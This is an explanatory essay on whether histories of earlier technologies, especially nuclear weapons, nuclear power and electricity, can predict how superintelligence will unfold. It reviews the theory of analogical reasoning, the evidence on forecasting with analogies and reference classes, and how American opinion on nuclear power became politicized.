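# Historical analogies for superintelligence: what earlier technologies can and cannot tell us

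## What are people comparing when they compare superintelligence with earlier technologies?

A historical analogy for superintelligence uses the history of an earlier technology, such as the atomic bomb or electricity, to predict what will happen with AI far more capable than humans. Some writers expect states to race for such AI as they raced for the bomb. Others expect AI to spread through the economy slowly and unevenly, as electricity did. There are many precedents to draw on. According to RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, every major new technology since the founding of the International Telegraph Union in 1865 has set off calls for new international laws and organizations. But people who make these comparisons often have different kinds of AI in mind, and sometimes different history.

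### Superintelligence and the AI of 2026

Superintelligence means AI that is much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A program that beats every human at the board game Go does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold, which Suleyman (2025) describes in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* as the point where AI matches human performance at all tasks.

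*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter definition of superintelligence than most. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, since otherwise they could win by building a superintelligence first.

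AI does not yet meet that standard, but it has proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. It has also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and it has found nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. Genewein and colleagues list all three results and judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

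Superintelligence does not exist yet, although a scientist writing in Asia Times points out that leading AI companies have made it their stated goal. Many published analogies are about present AI, or the AI of the next few years. To draw a conclusion about superintelligence from them, a writer must also argue that superintelligence resembles that AI in whatever way the lesson depends on, and writers often skip this step.

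### The parts of an analogy

The known historical case is the *source case*, and the less known case to which somebody wants to apply its lesson is the *target case*. The features they share give a reason to think the lesson applies to the target case. A difference that bears on whether it applies is a *disanalogy*.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), for example, discusses a 2024 proposal by Sastry and colleagues to control AI chips the way governments control uranium. The source case is the control of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed to make a nuclear bomb. The target case is advanced AI. Nuclear weapons and advanced AI both depend on a physical input that few suppliers can make, and the lesson is that a government can govern the technology by watching that input, without having to inspect everybody's software.

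Many differences between chips and uranium, such as the fact that uranium is mined and chips are manufactured, don't affect the proposal, but two do. Chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder for inspectors to find, which makes the policy more expensive to enforce. And once a developer has trained a model, anyone who obtains its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) can copy them, which is impossible with plutonium. This could defeat the policy, because a leak would let people run a dangerous model without having owned the chips that trained it. Sastry and colleagues accept both points and keep only the general logic of controlling an input.

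### The usual source cases

Six source cases, or pairs of them, come up again and again. People turn to them with different questions.

| Source case | Why people liken it to AI | Question they mainly put to it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Possible catastrophe; rivalry between states | Can the technology be controlled? |
| Nuclear power | Civilian benefits with a small chance of a severe accident | Who will believe the risk? |
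| Fossil fuels | Benefits now, harm later, and a rich industry in between | Who will believe the risk? |
| Steam and electricity | Uses in almost every trade | How fast will it spread? |
| The internet | A digital product that private firms build and run | How fast will it spread, and do light rules suffice? |
| Genetic engineering | Researchers who raise the alarm about their own work | Can scientists hold a technology back? |

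Steam and electricity are the standard examples of a *general-purpose technology*, one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. A forecaster can look at what happened to one such technology, or collect every one on record and ask how long they usually took to spread. The second method uses a *reference class*, a set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar enough to give a base rate. The next section considers whether either method predicts well.

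An earlier technology can be a useful comparison for one question and useless for another. People can learn little about treaties from the history of electricity, or about how offices adopt new tools from the history of the atomic bomb. Someone who says AI is like the bomb and someone who says it is like electricity may be answering different questions.

### How a source case brings a policy with it

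*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organization RAND, chose its cases mainly by looking at which precedents influential people were already drawing on. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had suggested an international overseer like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. A joint statement published by Mozilla called for openness and broad access, both norms of the early internet, though it did not name the internet. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had asked for a pause on large AI experiments, much as biologists had suspended certain DNA experiments in the 1970s. The remaining case is encryption, which the US government tried to contain with export controls.

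Vermeer compared the four technologies on a few traits. Nuclear technology endangers people, has both military and civilian uses, is expensive to enter, and depends on physical materials that inspectors can track. Encryption also raises security concerns and has military and civilian uses, but newcomers can enter cheaply and it involves little physical material to track. The internet posed no overt threat to safety when it began. Genetic engineering poses safety risks, involves physical material, and has low barriers to entry.

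Vermeer's advice depends on how AI turns out. If it is dangerous, expensive, and dependent on hardware that inspectors can watch, something like an "IAEA for AI" might work. If it poses little danger, governments can leave most rules to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer leans toward the model of genetic engineering, where trusted scientific bodies turned researchers' own norms into guidelines. Export controls failed to stop encryption algorithms and software from spreading, and the same could happen with AI.

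Choosing an earlier technology to compare with AI usually involves an assumption about AI itself. Someone who calls for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency has already assumed that AI is dangerous, expensive and trackable. An opponent who prefers the internet model may agree about the nuclear history and reject only those assumptions, so more history will not settle their dispute.

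The ratings also depend on what each case includes. Vermeer rates genetic engineering as having no military use, but only because the study leaves out synthetic biology and biological weapons. Including them would reverse the rating. Vermeer concludes that AI is "like all these examples, and none of them", but the study covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, and not superintelligence.

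*AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's 2023 catalog from the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies and frames for AI and what each one tends to emphasize to policymakers. Only a handful refer to historical technologies; others liken AI to a brain, an alien, a slave or a pollutant. Calling AI a strategic asset like nuclear weapons directs attention to races between states and proliferation, while calling it the new electricity emphasizes its many uses and who gains or loses. If AI is seen as just another software product, ordinary product-safety law looks like enough.

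The catalog offers historical and experimental evidence of how strong this pull is. The US military spoke for years of "cyberspace" as a domain of conflict, like land or sea, and Maas holds that this framing widened the military's role and helped bring about US Cyber Command. In a 2011 experiment, participants who read about crime as a "beast" favored policing and punishment, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on measures like those used in public health. Yet a majority of the "virus" group, though a smaller one, still preferred law and order. The experiment is the better guide to the size of the effect, because we can't see how Cyber Command's history would have gone under a different framing, and it suggests that the effect is small.

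### What has been added since 2024

The literature has grown since both works appeared. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) lists Maas's catalog alongside several newer taxonomies. *From tools to thieves* (2025) studied the public instead of experts, collecting metaphors for AI from more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. RAND (2025) published the proceedings of a workshop that compared AI with metallurgy, the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

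The largest body of work concerns nuclear technology. Hatz found 43 works that draw on it for lessons about governing AI, and they cover different aspects of it. Some are about the physicists of the 1940s who tried to keep fission research secret, others are about treaties between the superpowers, and a newer group is about how regulators oversee power plants. That last group has produced some of the most practical proposals, such as requiring developers to show, before they proceed, that certain risks stay below a set limit. Hatz also defends comparisons that fail, because if a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI, we can learn from the differences that explain why.

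Even the history of a single technology can support more than one policy. The Hoover Institution (2026) cites nuclear utilities after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant as a case of an industry regulating itself, alongside American stockbrokers, whose industry body works under a federal commission. The idea of an international inspectorate also comes from nuclear history, but it is a very different policy from self-regulation.

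*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with several earlier technologies at once. It uses nuclear technology to discuss AI's risks, the Industrial Revolution to discuss its effects on work, and fifty years of computing to show its continuity with the past. Each comparison is tied to different policies. The nuclear one supports outside audits and export controls, while the industrial one supports retraining, wage insurance and computing power as public infrastructure. Makrehchi treats the three comparisons as complementary, but they partly conflict, because a government that restricts access to powerful AI for safety will at some point undermine its own plan to make computing power widely available.

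In 2026, writers still disagreed about which earlier technology made the best comparison. Chakravorti (2026), writing in *Foreign Policy*, argued that nuclear weapons were a better analogy than the Industrial Revolution or electrification. Genewein and colleagues based part of their argument on industrialization instead. They predicted a "Cognitive Industrialization", in which AI turns mental work into a cheap, standardized commodity, as machines once did with manufacturing. They estimated that a computing job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand in ten years. Their comparison doesn't depend on superintelligence, because it holds even if the best models stop improving. Chakravorti is concerned with systemic risk and the need for coordination, so the two positions conflict less than they appear to.

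### When beliefs about a risk become political

Hatz sorts the nuclear literature into work on the early development of a technology, on security strategy, on international institutions and on domestic safety rules. None of these categories covers whether the public will come to believe in the danger. That is the main question that nuclear power and fossil fuels can help answer, and it needs its own terms.

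*Politicization* happens when beliefs about a factual risk, such as how likely a reactor is to melt down, come to follow political identity or interest rather than evidence. Whether a country should accept that risk in return for electricity is partly a question of values, and it is normal for parties to disagree about values.

People can also disagree honestly about the facts because they weigh thin evidence differently. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether AI will surpass large groups of human experts or turn out to be a "normal technology" with effects no larger than those of the internet. A reader can take either side without considering party politics. Strong new evidence should move both camps in the same direction if the disagreement is honest, whereas in a politicized dispute each camp tends to keep the position its allies hold.

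An issue can also attract political attention without becoming partisan. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a call to prohibit superintelligence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, names among the first signatories Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two prominent voices of the American right, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security advisor. The issue had not split these people by party, although the signatories are not a representative sample of voters.

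The usual measure of politicization among voters is the *partisan gap*, the difference in percentage points between supporters of two parties on the same survey question. If 60 percent of one party's supporters and 35 percent of the other's call a risk serious, the gap is 25 points. A gap alone does not prove politicization, because the two groups may differ in what they know or how they live. A gap can open through an *elite cue*, when a party leader or other trusted figure signals to followers what people like them believe. It can also open through *politicized skepticism*, when someone publicly voices doubt about a risk for some purpose other than understanding it better.

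A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible accident or disaster that puts a risk on the political agenda, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. Vermeer notes that the 2023 call to pause AI experiments was ignored, even by many who signed it, and suggests that the outcome might be different after an incident that made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risk.

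## How reliable is reasoning from a historical analogy?

People who argue from the atomic bomb, from electricity or from any other source case are using the same form of argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets it out in three lines, which come to this:

1. The source case and the target case are alike in some known ways.
2. The source case also has a further feature, Q.
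3. So the target case plausibly has Q as well, or something close to it.

The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true. Philosophers have looked for a general rule that separates good arguments of this form from bad ones, but nobody has found an acceptable one. They do have some useful tests. Psychologists have also studied how well people reason this way in practice.

### When a likeness supports a prediction

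The economist John Maynard Keynes named the parts of an analogy in 1921, and the philosopher of science Mary Hesse built a fuller theory in 1966. The known similarities are the *positive analogy*, and the known differences are the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* consists of features of the source case that the target case may or may not share, because nobody knows yet. The feature that the argument predicts starts out as one of these open questions. The proposal to control AI chips the way governments control uranium divides up like this:

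| Part of the analogy | Fissile material (source case) | AI chips (target case) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Few suppliers; no bomb without it | Few suppliers; no advanced model without them |
| Negative | Gives off radiation; each bomb needs its own supply | No radiation; one trained model can yield many copies |
| Neutral | Many states let inspectors in | Unknown |
| Prediction | Watching the material limits who has the bomb | Watching chips would limit who has dangerous AI |

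Counting similarities can mislead us about the strength of an analogy, because some similarities weaken the argument. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion a little more probable. But suppose we argue that simple life may exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, yet the argument is weaker for Mars today because cold is bad for life.

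Hesse therefore required that, in the source case, the features the two cases share help cause the feature the argument predicts. This is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning matched laboratory electricity, and predicted a thirteenth, that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. His prediction was reasonable even though he knew of no cause that connected the twelve to the thirteenth.

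The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a looser test in 2010. The source case must show a clear connection, causal, mathematical or otherwise, between the shared features and the predicted one. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target case, so no known difference between the cases may break it. In historical cases the connection is nearly always causal, so in practice the test is whether what produced the outcome last time is present again.

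One example of sound reasoning by analogy comes from pharmacology. In 1934, Schaumann was testing compounds chemically similar to morphine when he noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S. Only morphine had done that before. Schaumann guessed that meperidine would also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed it. The analogy was sound because a drug's effects depend on its chemistry, so the known similarities were relevant to the predicted one.

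As an example of an unsound analogy, suppose someone argues that AI will become a local monopoly with regulated prices because electricity supply did, and people use both in almost every trade and pay for both by the month. These similarities are real, but they have nothing to do with why electricity supply became a monopoly. A second electricity company would have had to run a second set of cables down every street, whereas an AI company can reach its customers over the same internet connection as its rivals.

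The comparison between chips and uranium passes Bartha's test only in part. The connection holds for a first bomb and a first advanced model, since nobody can build either without the controlled input. It is weaker for later copies of the model, because anyone with leaked weights can skip the training, though they still need chips to run it. The analogy therefore supports using chip controls to delay a first dangerous system, but gives much less support to relying on them to keep that system from spreading.

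How good an analogy has to be also depends on what it is used for. Franklin only wanted to show that the idea deserved a test, and he ended by asking for the experiment. An analogy can do that with fairly little evidence. Assigning a probability takes more evidence, and people who ask how superintelligence will turn out usually want a probability, since nobody can run the experiment first.

### How people pick their analogies

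*If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* (Spellman and Holyoak, 1992) summarizes laboratory work showing that people tend to recall a past case because it superficially resembles the present one. Once they have a case in mind, they are fairly good at comparing its causes with those of the new situation. Recall is the weak point, because people cannot compare the present with a case they do not think of.

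The best-known demonstration is *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich. He gave 42 political science students an invented international crisis and asked what the United States should do. The crisis was essentially the same for everybody, but the irrelevant details differed. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials were briefed in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, refugees fled in small boats and officials were briefed in Dean Rusk Hall (Rusk was secretary of state during the Vietnam War). Students who read the version that recalled the Second World War favored more forceful intervention.

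In two further experiments in the same work, Gilovich asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. The samples are small, so they are better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is. The coaches' results suggest that even people who know a field well can be swayed by irrelevant comparisons.

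Even people who agree on an analogy may interpret it differently. Spellman and Holyoak surveyed students in the two days after the Gulf War began in January 1991, when American politicians were comparing Saddam Hussein to Hitler. They asked the students to accept that comparison and say who the other participants corresponded to. Of the 42 whose answers were complete enough to analyze, 21 matched George Bush with Franklin Roosevelt and the United States with the United States of World War II. Another 13 matched Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain, and eight mixed the two. Both readings make sense, but they suggest different policies, because Britain went to war when Germany invaded Poland, while the United States waited until Japan attacked it. A comparison between AI and the atomic bomb is ambiguous in the same way. A leading AI company could correspond to the government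 that built the bomb or to one of its contractors, and the choice affects who ought to be in charge.

Leaders may decide on other grounds and add the history afterwards. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used government records and interviews with former officials to examine whether this happened in the American decisions of 1965 to escalate the war in Vietnam. Three precedents dominated the debate. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France gave in to Hitler and later faced a larger war. In Korea in 1950, American troops saved the South, but China entered the war when those troops advanced toward its border. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces defeated the French.

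Khong concluded that the analogies did influence the choice, by helping officials decide what kind of conflict they faced, what was at stake and which options would work. Munich made withdrawal look dangerous. Officials took Korea as evidence that ground troops could succeed if they did not provoke China, and President Johnson sent a large force but did not invade the North. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued that the French defeat was a better guide and pointed out differences between South Vietnam and South Korea. His colleagues heard these objections but mostly kept to the Korean precedent.

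Historical records can't settle what Johnson would have done if nobody had mentioned Korea. But Khong's account fits the experiments. Khong also found that officials kept a favored analogy after somebody had explained its flaws to them, which the experiments could not test.

The same thing happens with technological risks. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, by relying on a single comparable port, Milford Haven in Wales. Critics objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show it was safe. In 1996 the supertanker Sea Empress ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. The officials had treated a case that was still unfolding as if they knew how it ended. People who use the internet as a precedent for AI run the same risk, because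 the internet's effects are still unfolding too.

Knowing more history is not a complete remedy. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, reviewed the errors people make when they interpret the past. One was to exaggerate how predictable an event is when they can find a similar one in history, and both amateurs and professional historians did this.

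### Whether a method helps

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to government officials at Harvard, published a routine for using historical analogies better. Officials first write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear, and what they are presuming. Then, for each precedent anyone has raised, they list the likenesses and differences in two columns. They do this before discussing options, because people who already favor an option will look for a precedent to support it.

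One of Neustadt and May's cases was the swine flu scare of 1976. A young soldier had died at Fort Dix in New Jersey of a strain that seemed related to the 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. If officials had compared the two cases side by side, they would have listed as likenesses the apparent kinship of the viruses and the death of a healthy young man. The differences would have included antibiotics, which doctors in 1918 did not have for the pneumonia that often followed the flu, and the lack of any known spread of the new strain outside one army base. The comparison might have led officials to stockpile the vaccine and wait for a second outbreak, though it would not have shown that the risk was zero. The pandemic never came, and the government halted the vaccination program after about 40 million vaccinations, when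 reports linked the vaccine to a rare paralysis.

Neustadt and May supported their routine with case histories, which can't show whether it improves forecasts. Green and Armstrong tested a similar method. They sent experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam, and asked them to choose each outcome from a list of three to six options. Some experts simply gave their judgment. Others described as many analogous conflicts as they could, listed similarities and differences, rated each analogy's similarity from 0 to 10, and noted which listed outcome it suggested. The researchers then made the forecasts themselves, using the outcome suggested by the analogy each expert had rated most similar.

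Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, published the main results, and the working paper supplies the rest:

| How the forecast was made | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Structured analogies, expert gave only one | 38% |
| Structured analogies, expert gave two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

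The gain varied widely. Accuracy rose from 50 to 92 percent in the dam dispute but fell from 73 to 57 percent for the nurses. Neither working with colleagues nor long experience in managing conflicts helped. In 22 cases, experts made predictions that contradicted their own analogies. They were right 25 percent of the time, while the mechanical rule, applied to the same analogies, would have been right 45 percent. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that in a companion study of unaided experts, forecasts made with high confidence were right 28 percent of the time and those made with low confidence 41 percent.

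This is decent evidence that structure helps, but it rests on eight conflicts, and Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random. The 60 percent figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Experts who can recall several similar conflicts probably know more about that kind of conflict, so they might have done well under any method. In a follow-up, *Forecasting effectiveness of policy implementation strategies*, Savio and Nikolopoulos (2009) tested structured analogies with people of moderate expertise. Their samples were also small, and they recommended repeating the work with true experts.

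The larger problem is that the result may not carry over to AI. Takeovers and pay disputes are common, and an expert may have lived through several. Few people who forecast superintelligence took part in the early history of nuclear power or electrification, so most know those cases only second-hand. In Green and Armstrong's test, forecasts from second-hand analogies were right 37 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for analogies from the experience of the expert or someone close to them. Even the best group was wrong in two out of five forecasts, although the questions listed the correct answer among the choices.

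### The quarrel over reference classes

A forecaster who distrusts single analogies can use a reference class of similar past cases instead. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the value of this on a small team that was designing a high school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months to prepare their proposal. Kahneman then asked one of them, who had seen many such projects, how the others had gone. He said that about 40 percent of the teams had given up and that none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

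Kahneman called estimating from the details of a project the *inside view* and estimating from the record of similar projects the *outside view*. A 1994 experiment that Green and Armstrong summarize also favors the outside view. In it, 123 people predicted when they would finish a computer assignment. Those who had first recalled similar tasks were less optimistic and about twice as likely to finish by the time they had predicted.

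Kahneman's team agreed on what counted as a similar project, but people often disagree about what counts as similar to AI. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson argued that forecasters should compare advanced AI with the few occasions on which the whole economy sped up, such as the arrival of farming and of industry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who was then debating Hanson, objected to the method. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) and other essays, he argued that the evidence for the outside view comes from tasks like homework and Christmas shopping, where the new task resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble one another. He said this evidence does not show that the method works on something unlike anything in the class. He also argued that if two people each pick a class that favors their own conclusion, neither can persuade the other, a problem he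 later called "reference class tennis".

Yudkowsky preferred to reason from causes and draw only cautious, qualitative conclusions. Hanson replied that theories untested on familiar cases deserve little trust on unfamiliar ones. His objection has some merit, because Kahneman's team also reasoned from causes about their project, and almost everyone who misses a deadline believed the usual delays did not apply to them.

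Daniel Kokotajlo, another writer on AI forecasting, complained in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people had come to use the phrase for trend extrapolation, deference to experts and even the feeling that an idea sounds too strange to be true. Kahneman's evidence supports none of these uses. Most of what people call the outside view on AI is a loose comparison with one or two cases, and it has to be tested like any other analogy.

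Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for superintelligence itself, which some people say belongs to no reference class. It is weaker for questions about how people behave. Whether voters will divide by party over a risk, for example, depends largely on how voters and parties behave, and there are many past cases to study. For such questions, a forecaster can try several plausible classes and report all the answers. If they roughly agree, the choice of class matters little. If one class gives 20 percent and another gives 70, the forecaster should admit to not knowing rather than pick the number they prefer.

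### What five cases can show

Even when everybody accepts the class, it may be too small to say much. Take an invented example. A forecaster wants to know whether beliefs about a new technological risk will become partisan, finds five earlier risks, and judges that three of them did. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few cases, adds one to the count of cases that had the outcome and two to the total:

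(3 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 4/7, or about 57 percent.

The rule assumes that the forecaster initially considered every rate between 0 and 100 percent equally likely, and that the five cases are independent results of one underlying process. On those assumptions, the true rate has a 95 percent chance of lying between roughly 22 and 88 percent, a range too wide to rule out much.

Suppose a colleague argues that one of the three partisan cases was never really partisan, because the gap between the parties was small and soon closed. With two cases out of five, the estimate is 3/7, or 43 percent, and the interval runs from about 12 to 78 percent. A disagreement over one label has moved the forecast from "more likely than not" to "less likely than not". With 30 partisan cases out of 50, relabeling one would have moved the estimate by only two percentage points, but nobody has 50 well-documented cases of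 this kind. The few that exist may not be independent either, since two disputes in the same country in the same decades can have a common cause.

The calculation is also valid only if the five cases are a fair sample, and they seldom are. People remember a technological risk because there was a fight over it. Suppose there were 20 such risks and only three became partisan, a rate of 15 percent. A forecaster who remembers all three, but only two of the 17 that stayed quiet, again has three out of five and again gets 57 percent. The true rate falls outside the 95 percent interval because the interval accounts for chance variation in a fair sample, not for biased selection. Laplace's rule applied to all 20 cases gives 4/22, or about 18 percent. A forecaster can guard against this bias by writing down what counts as a case, and what counts as partisan, before looking at how any of the cases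 turned out.

Choosing cases by their outcome also hides what caused that outcome. A forecaster who studied only risks that became partisan might find that a rich industry had a stake in every one, and naturally blame the industry's money. If rich industries also had a stake in the risks that never became partisan, money alone couldn't be the explanation, but the forecaster would have no way to see this from the partisan cases.

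## How did nuclear power come to divide the public?

Most Americans supported nuclear power when it began in the 1950s, and its strongest supporters in Washington were Democrats. Republicans now support it more than Democrats do, and Americans have argued over its safety for half a century. Public support and orders for new reactors were both falling before the first of the three accidents that people often blame for the change: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

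### From optimism to protest

President Eisenhower called for the peaceful use of nuclear technology in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. The federal government subsidized the new industry and underwrote its risks under laws passed in 1954 and 1957, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025). The country's first full-scale plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter" within a generation.

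Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power, points out that Democratic senators such as Henry "Scoop" Jackson and Albert Gore Sr. pushed hardest for it. When conservative utility managers hesitated, the senators told them the alternative was publicly owned nuclear power. *Nuclear Cognition* (De Kirby and Nordhaus 2022), a review for the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, reports that until about 1977 polls consistently found 70 to 80 percent of Americans in favor of nuclear power.

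Opposition began locally. In the early 1960s protesters near San Francisco forced the cancellation of a plant at Bodega Bay. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) traces national groups such as Friends of the Earth and the Union of Concerned Scientists to local protests like this one.

According to the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose account de Kirby and Nordhaus follow, opponents of nuclear power first found scientists who doubted that reactors were safe. Press coverage then grew and became more negative, Congress and the courts got involved, and public opinion shifted last. Many of the dissenting scientists were biologists, and they objected to the people in charge of the technology as well as to the radiation. Barry Commoner, a cell biologist, complained to a rally in 1979 that utilities and oil companies "decide whether we get radiation with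 our power".

Opposing nuclear power became a cause for people, mostly on the left, who distrusted big business and government experts. Republican presidents signaled support for nuclear power. Ronald Reagan, for example, raised federal funding for nuclear energy by nearly 40 percent while cutting funding for solar power and conservation by two-thirds.

De Kirby and Nordhaus conclude that voters followed their leaders. The order of events fits this, although voters and leaders may also have been reacting to the same news. Most people held their opinions loosely, which supports the conclusion. In one survey, nearly 20 percent of those who opposed nuclear power also wanted the country to rely on it more.

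### Why reactors frightened people more than coal

Elite cues can explain which side people took, but not why reactors alarmed people more than coal plants, which kill far more people. Psychologists began studying this in the 1970s. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to handguns.

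Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, describe the procedure, which they later repeated. Some participants rated the benefits of each item and others rated the risk of dying from it. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky. Everybody then judged whether each risk was acceptable and rated each item on nine scales:

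- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- whether the people exposed understand the risk
- whether scientists understand it
- whether skill or care can prevent harm
- whether the risk is new
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread
- whether a mishap is likely to be fatal

Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind many ratings, and found two. *Dread risk* was high for hazards that seemed catastrophic, deadly and frightening on a gut level. *Unknown risk* was high for hazards that seemed new, involuntary, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. Nuclear power was at the extreme high end of both.

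In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared how lay people and experts ranked the risks of 30 activities and technologies. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. A third lay group, members of the Active Club, ranked it eighth, and experts ranked it about twentieth. The experts' ratings closely followed annual deaths from each item, while lay ratings followed them only moderately.

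Much of the disagreement was about disasters. Asked to imagine a disastrous year, almost 40 percent of the lay respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. An official safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year, which averages out to about one death every 600 years. Such an accident adds almost nothing to average deaths, but it still matters to people who care about the worst case, especially if they doubt the official odds.

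Radiation alone does not explain the public's fear of nuclear power. In *The perception gap*, Slovic (2012) notes that the public sees medical X-rays and natural radon gas as much less risky than nuclear power, while most radiation experts think people worry too little about X-rays and radon. Trust in the people who manage a hazard also affects how much risk the public will accept.

De Kirby and Nordhaus describe an experiment in which Abdulla and colleagues asked participants to put together an energy mix to cut carbon emissions. Two groups saw the calculated risk of each source, but only one group also saw what the source was. That group included 40 percent less nuclear power.

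The fear has lasted. When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study online in 2013 with 83 Americans, nuclear power got an average risk score of 64, second only to handguns at 77. Ordinary electric power got 33. Dread influenced the ratings more than it had in 1978. People can also feel that they understand a hazard better without fearing it less. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) surveyed a small sample just before and just after the accident and found that dread and perceived knowledge both rose.

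### Did Three Mile Island stop the industry?

On March 28, 1979, equipment failure and operator error caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Nearby residents received, on average, less radiation than people get from natural sources in two days, and federal regulators found no injuries. Gallup (2019) repeats the common view that the accident "effectively halted the expansion of nuclear power in the U.S."

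The dates don't fit that claim well. American utilities' reactor orders peaked in 1973, fell to a handful a year from 1975, and ended for that era in 1978. About 40 percent of all reactor cancellations also came before the accident. Building didn't stop immediately afterwards, either. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) counts 94 reactors now in operation, 44 of which started up in the 1980s. The number of American reactors peaked at 111 in 1990.

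Weak demand is one explanation for the fall in orders. After the 1973 oil crisis, the Nixon administration announced a plan for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but Americans' electricity use grew too slowly to require them, and coal plants competed to supply the added demand.

Cost was another factor. Heninger reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. He mainly blames federal safety rules, which grew stricter and often changed while a plant was under construction. But costs also rose in most other countries with reactors, so American rules can't fully explain the increase. South Korea was the exception, and its construction costs are about a quarter of the American level.

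Public fear is hard to separate from these causes because it may have worked through them. Frightened voters give regulators a reason to add rules, which raise costs. Heninger says he can't tell whether activists deliberately used regulation to make reactors unaffordable or whether the regulator had no incentive to keep costs down.

In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) try to isolate the effect of the Three Mile Island accident. They use the synthetic control method, which combines data from several other countries into an artificial United States that matches the real one before 1979. They treat the gap that opens afterwards as the effect of the accident, and estimate that without it the United States would have about 200 more reactors. Using patent data, they also argue that continued research would have made reactors about three times as powerful. In their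 scenario, nuclear power supplies 94 percent of the grid, and cleaner air prevents about 2.3 million premature deaths between 1979 and 2020.

The method can't separate the effect of the accident from anything else that affected the American industry at about the same time. Utilities order a reactor years before they finish it, so the collapse in orders from 1975 would have reduced later construction even without an accident. The claim about power is also doubtful, because the largest reactors of the late 1970s produced nearly 1.5 gigawatts and today's largest are only slightly bigger, even though some countries kept building. The 2.3 million deaths are therefore better read as a high estimate than as the likely toll.

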